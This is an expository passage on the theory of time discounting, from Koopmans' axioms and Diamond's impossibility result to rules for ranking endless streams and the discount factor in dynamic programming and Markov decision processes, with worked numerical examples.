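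We still need to show that γ is below 1. Let R(a) be the utility of consuming a forever. Consuming a forever is the same as consuming a once and then a forever, so R(a) = u(a) + γR(a). If γ were 1, u(a) would have to be 0 for every a, so the first period would never matter, which contradicts sensitivity. For any other γ, R(a) = u(a)/(1−γ).

If γ were above 1, the denominator would be negative and the ranking of constant programmes would reverse. Suppose γ = 1.1, a day of cake has utility 2 and a day of bread has utility 1. Cake forever is then worth −20 and bread forever −10. But ten days of cake followed by bread forever is worth about 5.9, and each extra day of cake raises the value. A person would always want another day of cake before switching to bread, yet would prefer bread forever to cake forever. Bleichrodt and colleagues rule this out with a condition they call tail robustness.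 If a programme is better than some constant programme, it must remain better when that constant replaces everything after a sufficiently distant date, and the same must hold for programmes that are worse. They then extend the result to programmes that never become constant by requiring each one to have an equally good constant programme.

The axioms determine the form of discounting, but they do not determine where γ lies between 0 and 1, and neither does Strotz's test of consistency. Anyone who wants to defend a high or a low γ needs another argument for how much the future should count.

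The theorem does guarantee that a person's ranking determines their γ uniquely. Suppose someone is indifferent between (5, 0, 0, …) and (0, 8, 0, …), and also between (8, 0, 0, …) and (5, 5, 0, …), and set u(0) = 0. These indifferences imply u(5) = γu(8) and u(8) = u(5) + γu(5). Together they give γ + γ² = 1, so γ is about 0.618. Choices between single dated rewards would not have been enough to determine γ, as Fiévet's discussion of Fishburn and Rubinstein showed.

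### What Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker corrected

Koopmans' postulates were more restrictive than he realised. He never stated exactly which programmes his ranking covered, and he speculated that his results would extend to unbounded consumption if he dropped the requirement of a best and a worst programme. Bleichrodt and colleagues show that the remaining postulates imply that utility is bounded when the ranking covers every possible programme.

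Their argument assumes that consumption is an amount of money with no upper limit. If utility also grew without limit, some programmes would have an infinite discounted sum. With u(x) = x and γ = 0.9, steady growth of 12% per period is enough. Any such programme must rank above every programme with a finite sum. There is no best finite-sum programme, since adding a little to the first period always gives a better one, and no worst infinite-sum programme, since taking a little away always gives a worse one. But Koopmans assumed that the values of U fill an interval, and an interval cannot split into a lower part with no highest point and an upper part with no lowest point, so one of the two groups must be empty. Constant programmes have finite sums, so no programme can have an infinite sum, and u must be bounded, which excludes even u(x) = x. Peter Fishburn had found the same flaw in Leonard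 Savage's 1954 axioms for choice under uncertainty.

They leave the set of programmes flexible. It must contain every programme that eventually becomes constant, and may include any others with a finite discounted sum. Those others had to be described without mentioning discounted sums, because an axiom that assumes the discounting formula cannot be used to justify it. Constant equivalents and tail robustness describe them in terms of preferences alone. The new version also needs continuity only for programmes that eventually become constant, and independence only for the first two periods, whereas several earlier proofs assumed more.

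One consequence is that the upper limit on γ depends on how fast consumption can grow. Suppose consumption can grow by a factor of G each period and utility is x^s, with s > 0. The discounted sum is finite only if γG^s is below 1. With growth of 2% a year, γ must be below about 0.990 if s = 1/2 and below about 0.980 if s = 1. The same γ can therefore satisfy the axioms in a stagnant economy but fail to give finite values in a growing one. Bleichrodt and colleagues leave aside γ ≥ 1, which they say would require considerable changes to the analysis.

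### Habit, variety and fairness

Ordinary tastes can easily violate independence. Someone who likes variety might prefer the meals (fish, pasta, fish) to (pasta, fish, fish), and also prefer (pasta, fish, pasta) to (fish, pasta, pasta). The third meal is the same within each pair, yet changing it from fish to pasta reverses the preferred order of the first two, so no discounted sum of utilities from separate meals can represent these preferences.

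Habits cause a more basic problem because they can also break the recursion. Someone who drank coffee today may want coffee tomorrow, but after a day without it may prefer tea, so their ranking of later programmes depends on the first period. Redefining the outcome, for example as "coffee, when used to coffee", can repair this. But then the first period affects which outcomes are possible later, and the axioms require rankings of streams that could never happen, such as one in which a person who has only ever drunk tea is used to coffee.

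Condition 3′a is also open to an ethical objection when the periods are generations. Asheim and colleagues (2009) propose that a sacrifice by the present generation cannot make things worse if it gives every later generation the same gain and leaves the present still better off than all of them. For example, a sacrifice might lower the present generation from level 10 to 8 and raise every later generation from 2 to 2.2. With γ = 0.9 and utility equal to the level, the discounted sum falls from 28 to 27.8, so discounting rejects the sacrifice. They prove that 3′a is incompatible with their principle, given the rest of their framework.

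The recursion itself is compatible with it. In one rule of this kind, the present counts only when it is worse off than the future. The two programmes are then equivalent to constant levels of 2 and 2.2, so the sacrifice is worthwhile. The drawback is that extra well-being for a generation already better off than its successors adds nothing to a programme's value.

### Finite lives and changing circumstances

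Stationarity compares a programme with a copy that starts one period earlier. If life ends after ten periods, the copy has an empty period at the end, so the comparison no longer makes sense as stated. Wakker (1988), in *Derived strengths of preference relations on coordinates*, notes that Koopmans' 1972 version of the theorem needs an infinite set of dates, and gives a separate result for a finite set.

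Filling the empty periods with zeros does not make the ranking stationary. Lattimore and Hutter's agent with a fixed final date is time consistent, but it is indifferent to a reward one period after that date and would want the same reward one period sooner.

Preferences can be stationary despite an uncertain lifespan if the risk of dying is constant, but human mortality rises with age. Suppose someone discounts only because they might die, and their risk of death is 1% over the coming year and 5% over the year that begins thirty years from now. They prefer 103 in a year to 100 today, since 103 × 0.99 is about 102. They also prefer 100 in thirty years to 103 in thirty-one, since 103 × 0.95 is about 98. These preferences violate stationarity, but they follow correctly from the risk of death.

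Changing circumstances have a similar effect. In January a household may prefer one extra load of firewood now to two next month, but prefer two loads in August to one in July. Describing the outcome as warmth instead of wood may restore stationarity, so whether the axioms hold depends partly on how the modeller describes outcomes. Markov decision processes include such circumstances in the state, and a later section discusses whether a constant γ is then justified.

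### How much impatience is in the continuity condition

Whether continuity already favours the near future depends on how the distance between two programmes is measured. Koopmans used the largest gap in any single period. On this measure, a permanent switch from 0 to 1 is just as large if it begins in a million years as if it begins tomorrow, so continuity alone gives no reason to neglect the distant future. Graciela Chichilnisky (1996) proposed a rule that mixes a discounted sum with the level that well-being approaches in the long run. Asheim and colleagues point out in their 2020 paper that this rule is continuous in Koopmans' sense and always gives some weight to the distant future. The rule does, however, violate Koopmans' stationarity condition.

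Beals and Koopmans used a different measure, in which two programmes are close if they nearly agree over a long enough initial stretch. With this measure, continuity does require that the remote future matter little. This requirement is so strong that even the discounted sum can fail it. If u(x) = x, a programme with nothing for n periods and then a single payment of γ^(−n) has a discounted value of 1 for every n. As n grows, these programmes approach the one with nothing at all, whose value is 0. Beals and Koopmans therefore required continuity only on the programmes that a given initial stock of capital makes possible, which rules out such payments.

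Tail robustness in the 2008 proof also directly assumes that the remote future matters little. But Bleichrodt and colleagues show that, for bounded programmes, monotonicity can replace it. Monotonicity requires that improving every period improves the programme. It assumes nothing about timing, so the derivation for bounded programmes does not need to assume that the remote future matters little.

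Some impatience follows even without a continuity condition. Asheim and colleagues credit a 2008 paper by Dutta with a result about the alternating programmes x = (1, 0, 1, 0, …) and y = (0, 1, 0, 1, …). Here x is y with a 1 in front, and y is x with a 0 in front. Suppose y were at least as good as x. By stationarity, (0, y) would be at least as good as (0, x), which is y. But x = (1, y) is better than (0, y), so x would be better than y, a contradiction. Therefore anyone who can compare the two must prefer x, which starts with 1.

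The exclusion of γ = 1 depends on a separate condition, that every endless constant programme has a finite utility. The argument from R(a) = u(a) + γR(a) does not apply over a finite number of periods, so the case against equal weights comes largely from requiring every endless programme to have a finite utility. Diamond proved a related result in 1965, that equal treatment of dates conflicts with continuity and sensitivity to every period.

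### Stationarity, time invariance and time consistency

Koopmans' axioms describe how someone ranks programmes at a single moment. Strotz asked whether that person will keep to the same ranking later. Writers often treat the two as the same, but Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, separates them using choices between dated payments.

Suppose that on day 0 a person prefers 100 on day 0 to 110 on day 1. Stationarity means that, still on day 0, they prefer 100 on day 30 to 110 on day 31, so only the payment dates change. Time invariance means that on day 30 they prefer 100 that day to 110 the next day, so the payment dates and the date of judgement shift together. Time consistency means that they rank the payments on days 30 and 31 the same way on day 30 as they did on day 0, so only the date of judgement changes.

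| Agent | Stationary | Time invariant | Time consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.9 at every age | yes | yes | yes |
| Weights 1/(1+t), with t counted from the present | no | yes | no |
| Weights 1/(1+t), with t counted from a fixed starting day | no | no | yes |
| γ = 0.9 before day 30 and 0.95 from then on | yes | no | no |

Halevy proves that any two of stationarity, time invariance and time consistency imply the third. Suppose someone prefers 100 on day 0 to 110 on day 1. If they are time invariant, then on day 30 they will prefer 100 that day to 110 the next. If they are also time consistent, they already have that preference on day 0, so they are stationary. If they are instead stationary and time consistent, then on day 0 they prefer 100 on day 30 to 110 on day 31, and they still do when day 30 comes, so they are time invariant. If they are stationary and time invariant, they prefer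 the 100 on day 30 to the 110 on day 31 whether they are choosing on day 0 or day 30, so they are time consistent.

Strotz's assumption that weights depend only on delay is time invariance, which makes consistency and stationarity equivalent. Without it, a person can satisfy all of Koopmans' axioms every day, with a different γ each day, and never keep to a plan.

In *Time consistency and stationarity*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz doubts that time invariance is as harmless as it looks. He imagines someone who enjoys wine occasionally but not every day. They had none yesterday and will have none tomorrow, but know that they will have some in nine days. They want wine today but not on day ten. When day ten comes, they still do not want it, so their preferences are time consistent but not stationary. Their preferences are not time invariant either, because they want wine now on day 0 but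 not on day ten. Schwarz argues that a dated option such as "wine on day ten" leaves out what surrounds it, and that Halevy assumes independence across time despite a footnote denying it. If people rank whole histories, including the past, time invariance and time consistency no longer imply stationarity. Halevy's proof remains valid for rankings of dated payments, but the objection limits its application to goods whose value depends on what came before.

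Halevy also tested the three properties on first-year economics students at the University of British Columbia. In the main experiment, students chose between a payment of $10 or $100 on one date and slightly different amounts a week later. They made one set of choices with the earlier payment immediate and a second with it four weeks away. Four weeks later they made the second set of choices again, now with the earlier payment immediate. The point at which a student switches to the later payment should be the same in the first and second sets if the student's preferences are stationary, in the first and third if they are time invariant, and in the second and third if they are time consistent.

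At least half of the students were time consistent, but only three-quarters of those had stationary preferences. About half of the inconsistent students also had stationary preferences, so a special preference for immediate rewards cannot explain their changes of mind. Halevy suggests that some of them had not foreseen how much cash they would need. The main experiment randomly paid out on either the earlier or the later choices, which might have encouraged students to give similar answers as a hedge. A second version that paid only on the later choices produced similar results. The samples were small, with 117 students in the main experiment and 59 in the second, and all the choices involved modest sums of money over a few weeks.

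## Ranking endless streams without discounting

The Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey compared endless paths without discounting nine years before Samuelson's article. In "A Mathematical Theory of Saving" (1928), he asked how much of its income a nation should save. Jonsson and Voorneveld (2018), in *The limit of discounted utilitarianism*, quote his claim that discounting the utility of future generations is "ethically indefensible" and "arises merely from the weakness of the imagination".

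### Shortfall from bliss

To avoid comparing infinite totals, Ramsey assumed a highest attainable level of enjoyment, which he called bliss, and ranked paths by their total shortfall from it. Suppose bliss is 10. Path A gives 6, 8, 9, 9.5 and so on. Its shortfall halves each period, so the total is 4 + 2 + 1 + … = 8. Path B starts higher, at 7, but its shortfall shrinks by only a fifth each period, so the total is 15. Ramsey's method therefore ranks A above B, while discounting reverses the ranking if γ is below about 0.59.

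To find the best rate of saving, Ramsey used an argument he credited to John Maynard Keynes. Suppose a nation saves s a year. If it saves one extra unit now, it reaches every later stage of its path 1/s years sooner. It spends that much less time at its present level of enjoyment U and that much more at bliss B, a gain of (B − U)/s. In return, it gives up U′, the enjoyment it would have had from consuming the unit. On the best path the gain equals the loss, so s × U′ = B − U.

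The method fails when the total shortfall is infinite. A path that settles at 9 and one that settles at 8 both have an infinite total shortfall, although the first is better at every date once both have settled. The method also needs bliss to exist, which rules out enjoyment growing without limit.

### Diamond's impossibility result

Peter Diamond showed that no refinement of Ramsey's method can have every property we might want. His result involves three conditions:

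- Finite anonymity: swapping the levels of any two periods leaves a stream exactly as good as before.
- Strong Pareto: if one stream is at least as good as another in every period and better in at least one, it is the better stream.
- Continuity: if a sequence of streams approaches u, and every stream in the sequence is at least as good as v, then u is at least as good as v. Likewise, if v is at least as good as every stream in the sequence, it is at least as good as u.

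Diamond (1965), in *The Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams*, used both of the measures of closeness described earlier. Under the one based on a long initial stretch, finite anonymity and continuity together conflict with strong Pareto. Finite anonymity makes (1, 0, 0, …) as good as a stream whose only 1 comes in period 1,000 or period 1,000,000. As the 1 moves later, these streams approach (0, 0, 0, …), so continuity makes (0, 0, 0, …) as good as (1, 0, 0, …), but strong Pareto ranks (1, 0, 0, …) higher.

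With the largest-gap measure, the proof needs a more elaborate stream. Let w be a list that contains every fraction between 0 and 1, and compare (0, w) with (1, w). By strong Pareto, (1, w) is better. Now reorder only the entries 1, 0.9, 0.8, …, 0.1 of (1, w), putting 0.1 in the first period, 0.2 where 0.1 was, 0.3 where 0.2 was, and so on, ending with 1 where 0.9 was. By finite anonymity, the new stream is exactly as good as (1, w). But it differs from (0, w) by 0.1 in ten periods and matches it in all others. Steps of 0.01 reduce the largest gap to 0.01, and smaller steps reduce it further. By continuity, (0, w) must be at least as good as (1, w), which contradicts strong Pareto.

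Any ranking of endless streams must therefore give up finite anonymity, continuity or strong Pareto. The discounted sum violates finite anonymity. Comparing running totals violates continuity and also leaves some pairs unranked. The long-run average is continuous but violates strong Pareto.

Dropping continuity alone does not lead to a usable rule. Jonsson and Voorneveld cite a 2003 proof by Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra that no numerical function, continuous or not, satisfies both strong Pareto and finite anonymity. Lars-Gunnar Svensson had shown in 1980 that complete rankings with both properties exist. William Zame and Luc Lauwers later showed that proving this requires the axiom of choice, which asserts that certain objects exist without saying how to construct them, so nobody can write down such a ranking and apply it.

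### The overtaking criterion

The overtaking criterion, which Jonsson and Voorneveld attribute to Carl Christian von Weizsäcker (1965), compares running totals. Stream u is at least as good as stream v if, after some date, the running total of u is never below that of v. Stream u is strictly better if v is not also at least as good as u. In Ramsey's problem, path A is behind path B for the first two periods and ahead from the third onwards, so A overtakes B. The criterion does not need a bliss level, and it also ranks a path that settles at 9 above one that settles at 8.

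Writers define overtaking in slightly different ways. Ord's *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) requires the better stream's running total to stay strictly ahead. David Gale's 1967 version, the catching-up criterion, allows it to be behind as long as the gap shrinks to zero. For example, the running total of (1/2, 1/4, 1/8, …) is always ahead of that of the same stream delayed by one period, (0, 1/2, 1/4, …). Overtaking prefers the first stream, while catching-up treats them as equal because both add up to 1. Nakamura's *The Cesàro average criterion on infinite utility streams and its extensions* (2025) uses "catching-up" for the rule that Jonsson and Voorneveld call overtaking.

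Overtaking cannot rank two streams if the lead in their running totals keeps switching between them. One example is (1, 0, 1, 0, …) and the same stream delayed by one period with 1/2 in the first place, (1/2, 1, 0, 1, 0, …). The first is ahead by 1/2 after one period, behind by 1/2 after two, ahead by 1/2 after three, and so on. Catching-up cannot rank them either, because each stream keeps falling behind the other.

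### The alternating streams

Researchers have often tested these rules on the streams (1, 0, 1, 0, …) and (0, 1, 0, 1, …). The running total of the first is ahead by 1 after every odd period and equal after every even one. Because it is never behind, overtaking ranks the first stream higher. Ord's stricter definition does not rank the two, because their totals keep becoming equal again. Both streams have a long-run average of 1/2, so the average criterion ranks them equally.

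The discounted sum of the first minus that of the second is

1 − γ + γ² − γ³ + … = 1/(1+γ).

The first stream's lead is 0.667 at γ = 0.5, 0.526 at γ = 0.9 and 0.503 at γ = 0.99, and it tends to half a unit as γ approaches 1. The table gives two more comparisons.

| Rule | (1,0,1,0,…) or (0,1,0,1,…) | (1,0,1,0,…) or (½,1,0,1,0,…) | (1,1,1,…) or (0,1,1,…) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted sum, γ = 0.9 | first, by 0.526 | first, by 0.026 | first, by 1 |
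| Overtaking (never behind) | first | cannot rank | first |
| Overtaking (always ahead) | cannot rank | cannot rank | first |
| Long-run average | equal | equal | equal |
| Limit of discounted sums | first, by ½ | equal | first, by 1 |

The long-run average is also a limit of discounted values, but each discounted sum is first multiplied by 1−γ, which turns it into a weighted average of the stream's levels. Nakamura notes that as γ approaches 1 this weighted average converges to the long-run average whenever the latter exists, a result that goes back to Georg Frobenius in 1880. The multiplication also shrinks any finite lead to 0 in the limit. At γ = 0.99, the lead of 0.503 is already down to 0.005. The same two limits appear in Markov decision processes as average reward and Blackwell optimality.

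Some economists think the alternating streams should count as equal, since swapping every neighbouring pair of periods turns one into the other. But this takes infinitely many swaps, and finite anonymity covers only finitely many. Ord gives a reason not to extend anonymity to all infinite reorderings or to delays. Although a delay seems to change only the timing, delaying (1, 2, 3, …) by one period gives (0, 1, 2, 3, …), which is 1 lower in every period, so strong Pareto makes it worse. Dutta's argument, described earlier, rules out a tie between the alternating streams in the same way.

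### Ranking by the limit of discounted sums

Jonsson and Voorneveld generalize the last row of the table into a rule they call limit-discounted utilitarianism. Stream u is at least as good as v if the discounted sum of the differences u_t − v_t has a lower limit of at least 0 as γ approaches 1. The rule discounts for every γ below 1, but in the limit it treats any two dates equally.

They show that the rule satisfies strong Pareto, finite anonymity and stationarity. If one stream is at least as good as another under overtaking or catching-up, it is also at least as good under the new rule, although a strict preference sometimes becomes a tie, as with (1/2, 1/4, 1/8, …) and its delayed copy. The new rule also ranks pairs that those two rules cannot. It fails Diamond's continuity condition but satisfies a weaker one, under which u is at least as good as v if, for every large enough n, the first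 n periods of u followed by zeros are at least as good as the first n periods of v followed by zeros.

Jonsson and Voorneveld also derive the rule from axioms. Besides strong Pareto, they assume that adding the same stream to both options does not change their ranking. They also assume that delaying a stream by one period and putting its long-run average in the empty first period leaves it exactly as good as before. These three assumptions determine the ranking of every pair of streams whose difference has a finite sum or eventually repeats in a cycle.

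For a repeating stream, more familiar conditions imply that the payoff that compensates for a one-period delay is the stream's average. Take u = (a, b, a, b, …) and suppose that (c, u), which delays u by one period and puts c first, is as good as u. By stationarity, (c, c, u) is as good as (c, u), and so as good as u. But (c, c, u) and u differ only in their first two periods, which are c, c in one and a, b in the other. If all dates count equally, the two streams can be equally good only if 2c = a + b, so c is the average. The stream (0, 1, 0, 1, …) is (1, 0, 1, 0, …) delayed by one period with 0 put first instead of 1/2, which accounts for its deficit of 1/2 in the table.

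The rule still cannot rank every pair of streams. Consider a stream that gives 1 for one period, 0 for two, 1 for four, 0 for eight and so on. Its running average keeps swinging between about one-third and two-thirds, and its discounted average does too, though less widely, as the discount factor approaches 1. None of the undiscounted rules in the table can rank this stream against a constant 1/2.

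### Weakening Pareto to keep completeness

Nakamura instead weakens strong Pareto, and his ranking is complete and continuous and satisfies finite anonymity. His condition, uniform Pareto, requires one stream to rank above another only if it is better in every period by at least some fixed amount ε > 0. The stream (1, 1/2, 1/3, …) is better than (0, 0, 0, …) in every period, but its gains shrink towards zero, so uniform Pareto does not require it to rank higher.

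He adds two further conditions. The first is that raising or lowering one period by the same amount in both streams does not change their ranking. Together with anonymity, this makes it irrelevant how a fixed total is divided between two periods. For example, suppose (3, 1, …) and (2, 2, …) have the same later periods. Adding 1 to the second period of each gives (3, 2, …) and (2, 3, …), which are equally good because they are reorderings of each other, so the originals are equally good too. Repeating this step can level out any finite run of periods to its average.

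The second condition, mean consistency, extends this to endless streams. For any T, a stream can be modified by keeping its first T periods and replacing every later value with the average of those periods. If the modified u is at least as good as the modified v for every large enough T, then u is at least as good as v. Nakamura proves that, among streams that have a long-run average, ranking by that average is the only complete ranking that meets these conditions. Li and Wakker (2024), in *A simple and general axiomatization of average utility maximization for infinite streams*, derive the average criterion from different axioms.

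The main advance over earlier work concerns bounded streams without a long-run average. Nakamura shows that if a complete ranking of all bounded streams meets his conditions, it must agree with the long-run average wherever that average exists. It must also respect overtaking, so u must be at least as good as v if the running total of u is eventually never behind that of v. The conditions still leave some freedom, and do not determine a single value for the stream with ever longer runs of 1 and 0.

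Changes to a finite number of periods don't affect his ranking. A million generations in misery followed by endless good ones rank exactly as high as good generations from the start. *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto* (2026) studies a more demanding condition, that a stream is better whenever all but finitely many generations are better off. The paper also cites a 2021 result on an even stronger condition, roughly that a stream is better if the share of generations that are better off tends to 100%. A numerical function can satisfy both that condition and anonymity only if each generation's utility has finitely many possible levels.

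### The case for discounting

The discounted sum ranks every pair of bounded streams. Under overtaking, two policies may be impossible to rank, and there may be no best policy. In an example from Lattimore and Hutter, a single reward grows the longer the agent waits to take it. Taking it one step later is always better under overtaking, so no plan to take it is best, and waiting forever is worse than every such plan. Jonsson (2022), in *An axiomatic approach to Markov decision processes*, notes that even finite decision processes may have no policy that is best in a strong overtaking sense.

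Discounting also limits how much the present generation can be asked to give up. Suppose the present generation could fall from 100 to 1 so that every later generation rises from 100 to 100.01. Overtaking ranks this as an improvement because the total gain exceeds the loss of 99 after 9,900 generations. The long-run average does too, and would even if the first thousand generations had to make the same sacrifice. Under discounting, a permanent gain of ε starting next period is worth εγ/(1−γ). At γ = 0.99 the gain here is worth only 0.99, so the sacrifice is far too large. The limit depends on γ, however, and at γ = 0.99995 the gain is worth about 200, which makes the change an improvement.

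These arguments persuaded some economists who disliked discounting. Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern (2018), in *Should We Discount the Welfare of Future Generations?*, describe Kenneth Arrow as accepting, with some reluctance, Koopmans' case against treating all generations equally. *The Phelps-Koopmans Theorem and Potential Optimality* describes Koopmans himself as "quite uncomfortable" with his result, citing his writings of 1964 and 1972.

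One objection is that convergence is a poor reason to change how we value finite streams. Ord argues that economists adopted discounting partly to solve a technical problem that has technical solutions. His own solution uses the hyperreals, a number system with many different infinite numbers. It gives (1, 1, 1, …) the value ω, (2, 2, 2, …) the value 2ω and (0, 1, 1, …) the value ω − 1. However, it ranks streams the same way as his version of overtaking unless one makes an arbitrary choice about how to construct the hyperreals. He also notes that the problem can arise without an endless future, because the expected length of the future can be infinite if the risk of extinction is constant but we do not know how low it is. Sozou's hyperbolic weights give an infinite expected length.

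Discounting can also favor the present at the expense of later generations. Asheim and colleagues (2009) cite a model by Partha Dasgupta and Geoffrey Heal of an economy that depends on capital and an exhaustible resource. In that model, any positive discount rate undermines the well-being of generations in the far future, even when the economy could follow a path on which well-being never falls.

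In 2012, Stéphane Zuber and Geir Asheim proposed a rule that limits sacrifice without discounting by date. It gives the most weight to the worst-off generation, less to the next worst-off and so on, whenever they live. In the example, the sacrifice would make the present generation the worst off, so the rule rejects it, as an ordinary discounter with the same γ would. The rule satisfies finite anonymity but not strong Pareto, since it treats (2, 1, 1, …) and (1, 1, 1, …) as equally good. Asheim and colleagues add in their 2020 paper that the rule is not stationary, and that keeping it time consistent would mean letting the well-being of past generations affect how we rank the future.

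## Why dynamic programming adopted a discount factor

Dynamic programming solves a long chain of decisions by calculating the value of each state. The agent can then compare actions by their immediate reward and the value of the states they lead to. The mathematicians who developed it in the 1950s faced the same infinite totals as Ramsey. They wanted a finite value they could calculate for problems with no fixed end, rather than axioms about preferences.

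### Shapley's games that may stop

*Stochastic Games* (Shapley, 1953) studies two players who move among a finite set of positions. In each position, both choose an action at the same time, and one pays the other an amount that depends on the position and the two actions. Play then either stops or moves to another position, with probabilities that also depend on the position and the actions. The chance of stopping is always above zero.

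*Shapley's Stochastic Games*, a set of lecture notes on Shapley's paper, shows why a positive chance of stopping in every round keeps the expected total payment finite. Let s be the smallest chance of stopping and M the largest payment. Play reaches the second round with probability at most 1−s, the third with probability at most (1−s)², and so on, so the expected total is at most M + (1−s)M + (1−s)²M + … = M/s. For example, if no payment exceeds 10 and play always has at least a 5% chance of stopping, the expected total cannot exceed 200.

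The value Φ of each position k satisfies the equation

Φ^k = val( a^k_ij + Σ_l p^kl_ij Φ^l ),

where a^k_ij is the payment when the players choose i and j, and p^kl_ij is the probability of moving on to position l. The operator "val" gives the value of a single round with the payoffs in brackets, which is the average amount that one player can guarantee and the other can hold them to. According to a German review of the paper, these equations have only one solution, and both players have optimal strategies that depend only on the current position.

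The equation has no discount factor because the probabilities p add up to less than 1. But if the chance of stopping is always 1−γ, each p equals γ times an ordinary transition probability, and the equation becomes that of a discounted game. Constant discounting is a special case of Shapley's model, in which the chance of stopping can vary with the position and what both players do.

Games that never stop need other methods. Dean Gillette studied games with zero stop probabilities in 1957. For endless games, the Encyclopedia of Mathematics article *Stochastic game* describes a payoff based on the long-run average. The existence proofs it reports assume ergodicity, which roughly means that the starting position does not affect long-run behavior.

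### Bellman's growing totals and Howard's interest rate

Bellman (1957), in *A Markovian Decision Process*, considered a machine whose parts wear out. At each stage the owner decides whether to keep producing, inspect the parts or replace them, and wants the lowest average cost per item. Bellman wrote the general problem as

f_N(i) = max_q [ b_i(q) + Σ_j a_ij(q) f_(N−1)(j) ],

where f_N(i) is the best expected total over N stages from state i, q is a decision, b_i(q) is its immediate return and a_ij(q) is the probability that it leads to state j. For costs, a minimum replaces the maximum.

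The paper has no discount factor. Bellman proved instead that the total grows by a constant r per stage in the long run, so that f_N(i) stays within a fixed distance of Nr. His proof assumes that, under every decision, the probability of moving from any state to any other is above some fixed positive minimum. He noted that a weaker condition would do, provided the states form "one interlinked system". If the machine could end up in either of two separate groups of states, one costing 1 per item and the other 2, no single r would describe its long-run cost.

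A problem with a fixed number of stages requires a separate set of values for each number of stages left. In his 1957 book *Dynamic Programming*, Bellman approximated the resulting system of equations with a single equation, which is simpler to work with but needs a finite solution. Dewanto and Gallagher trace the discounted total in Markov decision processes to Bellman's work of that year.

Ronald Howard's *Dynamic Programming and Markov Processes* (1960) treated both average reward and total discounted reward. In the discounted case, he interpreted γ as the present value of one unit of money received one step later, which is the economist's 1/(1+ρ). At an interest rate of 10% a year, an owner who inspects a machine every week should use γ ≈ 0.998. A weekly γ of 0.9 would imply an interest rate of almost 24,000% a year.

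Howard also introduced policy iteration. We choose a policy, calculate its value in every state, switch to any action that looks better under those values, and repeat. With γ below 1, each round improves the policy until no better action exists. The process ends because a finite problem has only finitely many deterministic policies.

### Random stopping as discounting

Suppose that after each reward a process continues with probability γ and stops for good with probability 1−γ, whatever the agent does. The agent receives r₀ for certain, r₁ with probability γ, r₂ with probability γ² and so on. Its expected undiscounted total is therefore

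E[r₀] + γE[r₁] + γ²E[r₂] + …,

which is exactly the expected discounted sum. The average number of rewards is 1/(1−γ), so the effective horizon is also the expected lifetime of the process.

The discounted sum and the total reward under random stopping agree only on average. If a process pays 1 at every step and γ is 0.9, the discounted sum is exactly 10. If the process instead stops with probability 0.1 after each payment, the total reward also averages 10, but 41% of runs end within five steps and 35% last more than ten, so a risk-averse agent would prefer the certain 10.

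The equivalence also fails when the chance of stopping depends on what the agent does. Dewanto and Gallagher note that a constant γ may then be inaccurate. Bellman and Lehman, in *A Functional Equation in the Theory of Dynamic Programming and Its Generalizations*, studied an early example with two gold mines, Anaconda and Bonanza, and one delicate machine. Each time the owner uses the machine, it either brings up a certain fraction of the gold in that mine or breaks for good and brings up nothing. If the mines hold x and y, the best expected total is

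f(x, y) = max[ p₁(r₁x + f((1−r₁)x, y)), p₂(r₂y + f(x, (1−r₂)y)) ],

where p₁ and p₂ are the chances that the machine survives in each mine and r₁ and r₂ are the fractions it brings up. The survival chance multiplies everything that comes later, so each mine has its own discount factor.

Suppose each mine holds 100 units of gold. In Anaconda the machine survives 90% of the time and brings up a fifth of the gold, so the expected yield is 18. In Bonanza it survives half the time and brings up half the gold, so the expected yield is 25. If the owner plans to use the machine once in each mine, the total expected yield is 18 + 0.9 × 25 = 40.5 starting with Anaconda and 25 + 0.5 × 18 = 34 starting with Bonanza. In either order the machine has a 45% chance of surviving both uses, and if it does, the same amount of gold remains in each mine, so Anaconda should come first.

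A planner who used one γ for both mines would compare 18 + 25γ with 25 + 18γ and wrongly start with Bonanza for every γ below 1. To avoid this mistake, the planner must either let the discount factor depend on the state and action, or follow Shapley by including the chance of stopping in the transition probabilities and adding up undiscounted rewards. A constant γ can also fail when the agent cannot affect the risk. Sozou showed that a constant but unknown risk produces weights that are not exponential.

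### Why the calculation converges

An endless problem has no last stage from which to work backwards, so we need another way to find the values. The Bellman update takes a list v of estimated values, one for each state, and produces a new list Bv:

(Bv)(s) = max_a [ r(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′) ].

The new estimate for a state is the best available sum of the immediate reward and the discounted estimate of what follows. One pass through all the states is called a sweep.

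Let D be the largest difference between two lists v and w in any state. For a given state and action, the reward r(s, a) is the same in both brackets, so it cancels when we subtract one from the other. This leaves γ times a weighted average of the differences between v and w, which is at most γD. Let a be the best action according to v. Its bracket under w is lower by at most γD, and the best bracket under w is at least as high as that one, so (Bw)(s) is at most γD below (Bv)(s). Swapping v and w gives the same limit in the other direction. One sweep therefore shrinks the largest difference from D to γD or less, and such an update is called a contraction.

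Suppose we start from any list v₀ and update it repeatedly to get v₁, v₂ and so on. If the first sweep changes each value by at most C, the second changes each by at most γC, the third by at most γ²C, and so on. All the changes after sweep k add up to at most γ^k C/(1−γ), which tends to zero as k grows, so the estimates approach a limit v*.

Updating v* leaves it unchanged. As k grows, v_k approaches v*, so Bv_k approaches Bv*. But Bv_k is v_(k+1), which also approaches v*, so Bv* equals v*. If a sweep also left another list w unchanged, the largest difference D between w and v* would stay the same. But a sweep reduces D to at most γD, so D must be zero and w equals v*. This is a special case of Stefan Banach's fixed-point theorem.

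If we start from zero everywhere, v_k is the best expected discounted total reward over k steps, so v* is the optimal value over an infinite horizon. The error after k sweeps is at most γ^k r_max/(1−γ), where r_max is the largest possible absolute reward. The table sets r_max = 1.

| γ | Error bound before any sweeps | Sweeps to cut the bound a thousandfold | Sweeps to bring it to 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
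| 0.9 | 10 | 66 | 66 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 688 | 917 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 6,905 | 11,508 |

A higher γ thus requires more computation and makes errors in the estimates matter more. Suppose every estimate is within ε of the true value and the agent picks the action that looks best. Let L be the most it can lose, compared with the optimal value, from any state. The agent can lose up to 2γε at the current step because of errors in the estimates, and up to another γL from the next state onwards, so L ≤ 2γε + γL, or L ≤ 2γε/(1−γ). With ε = 0.01, the loss is at most 0.18 at γ = 0.9 but could be nearly 20 at γ = 0.999. Each is about 2% of the largest possible value for that γ.

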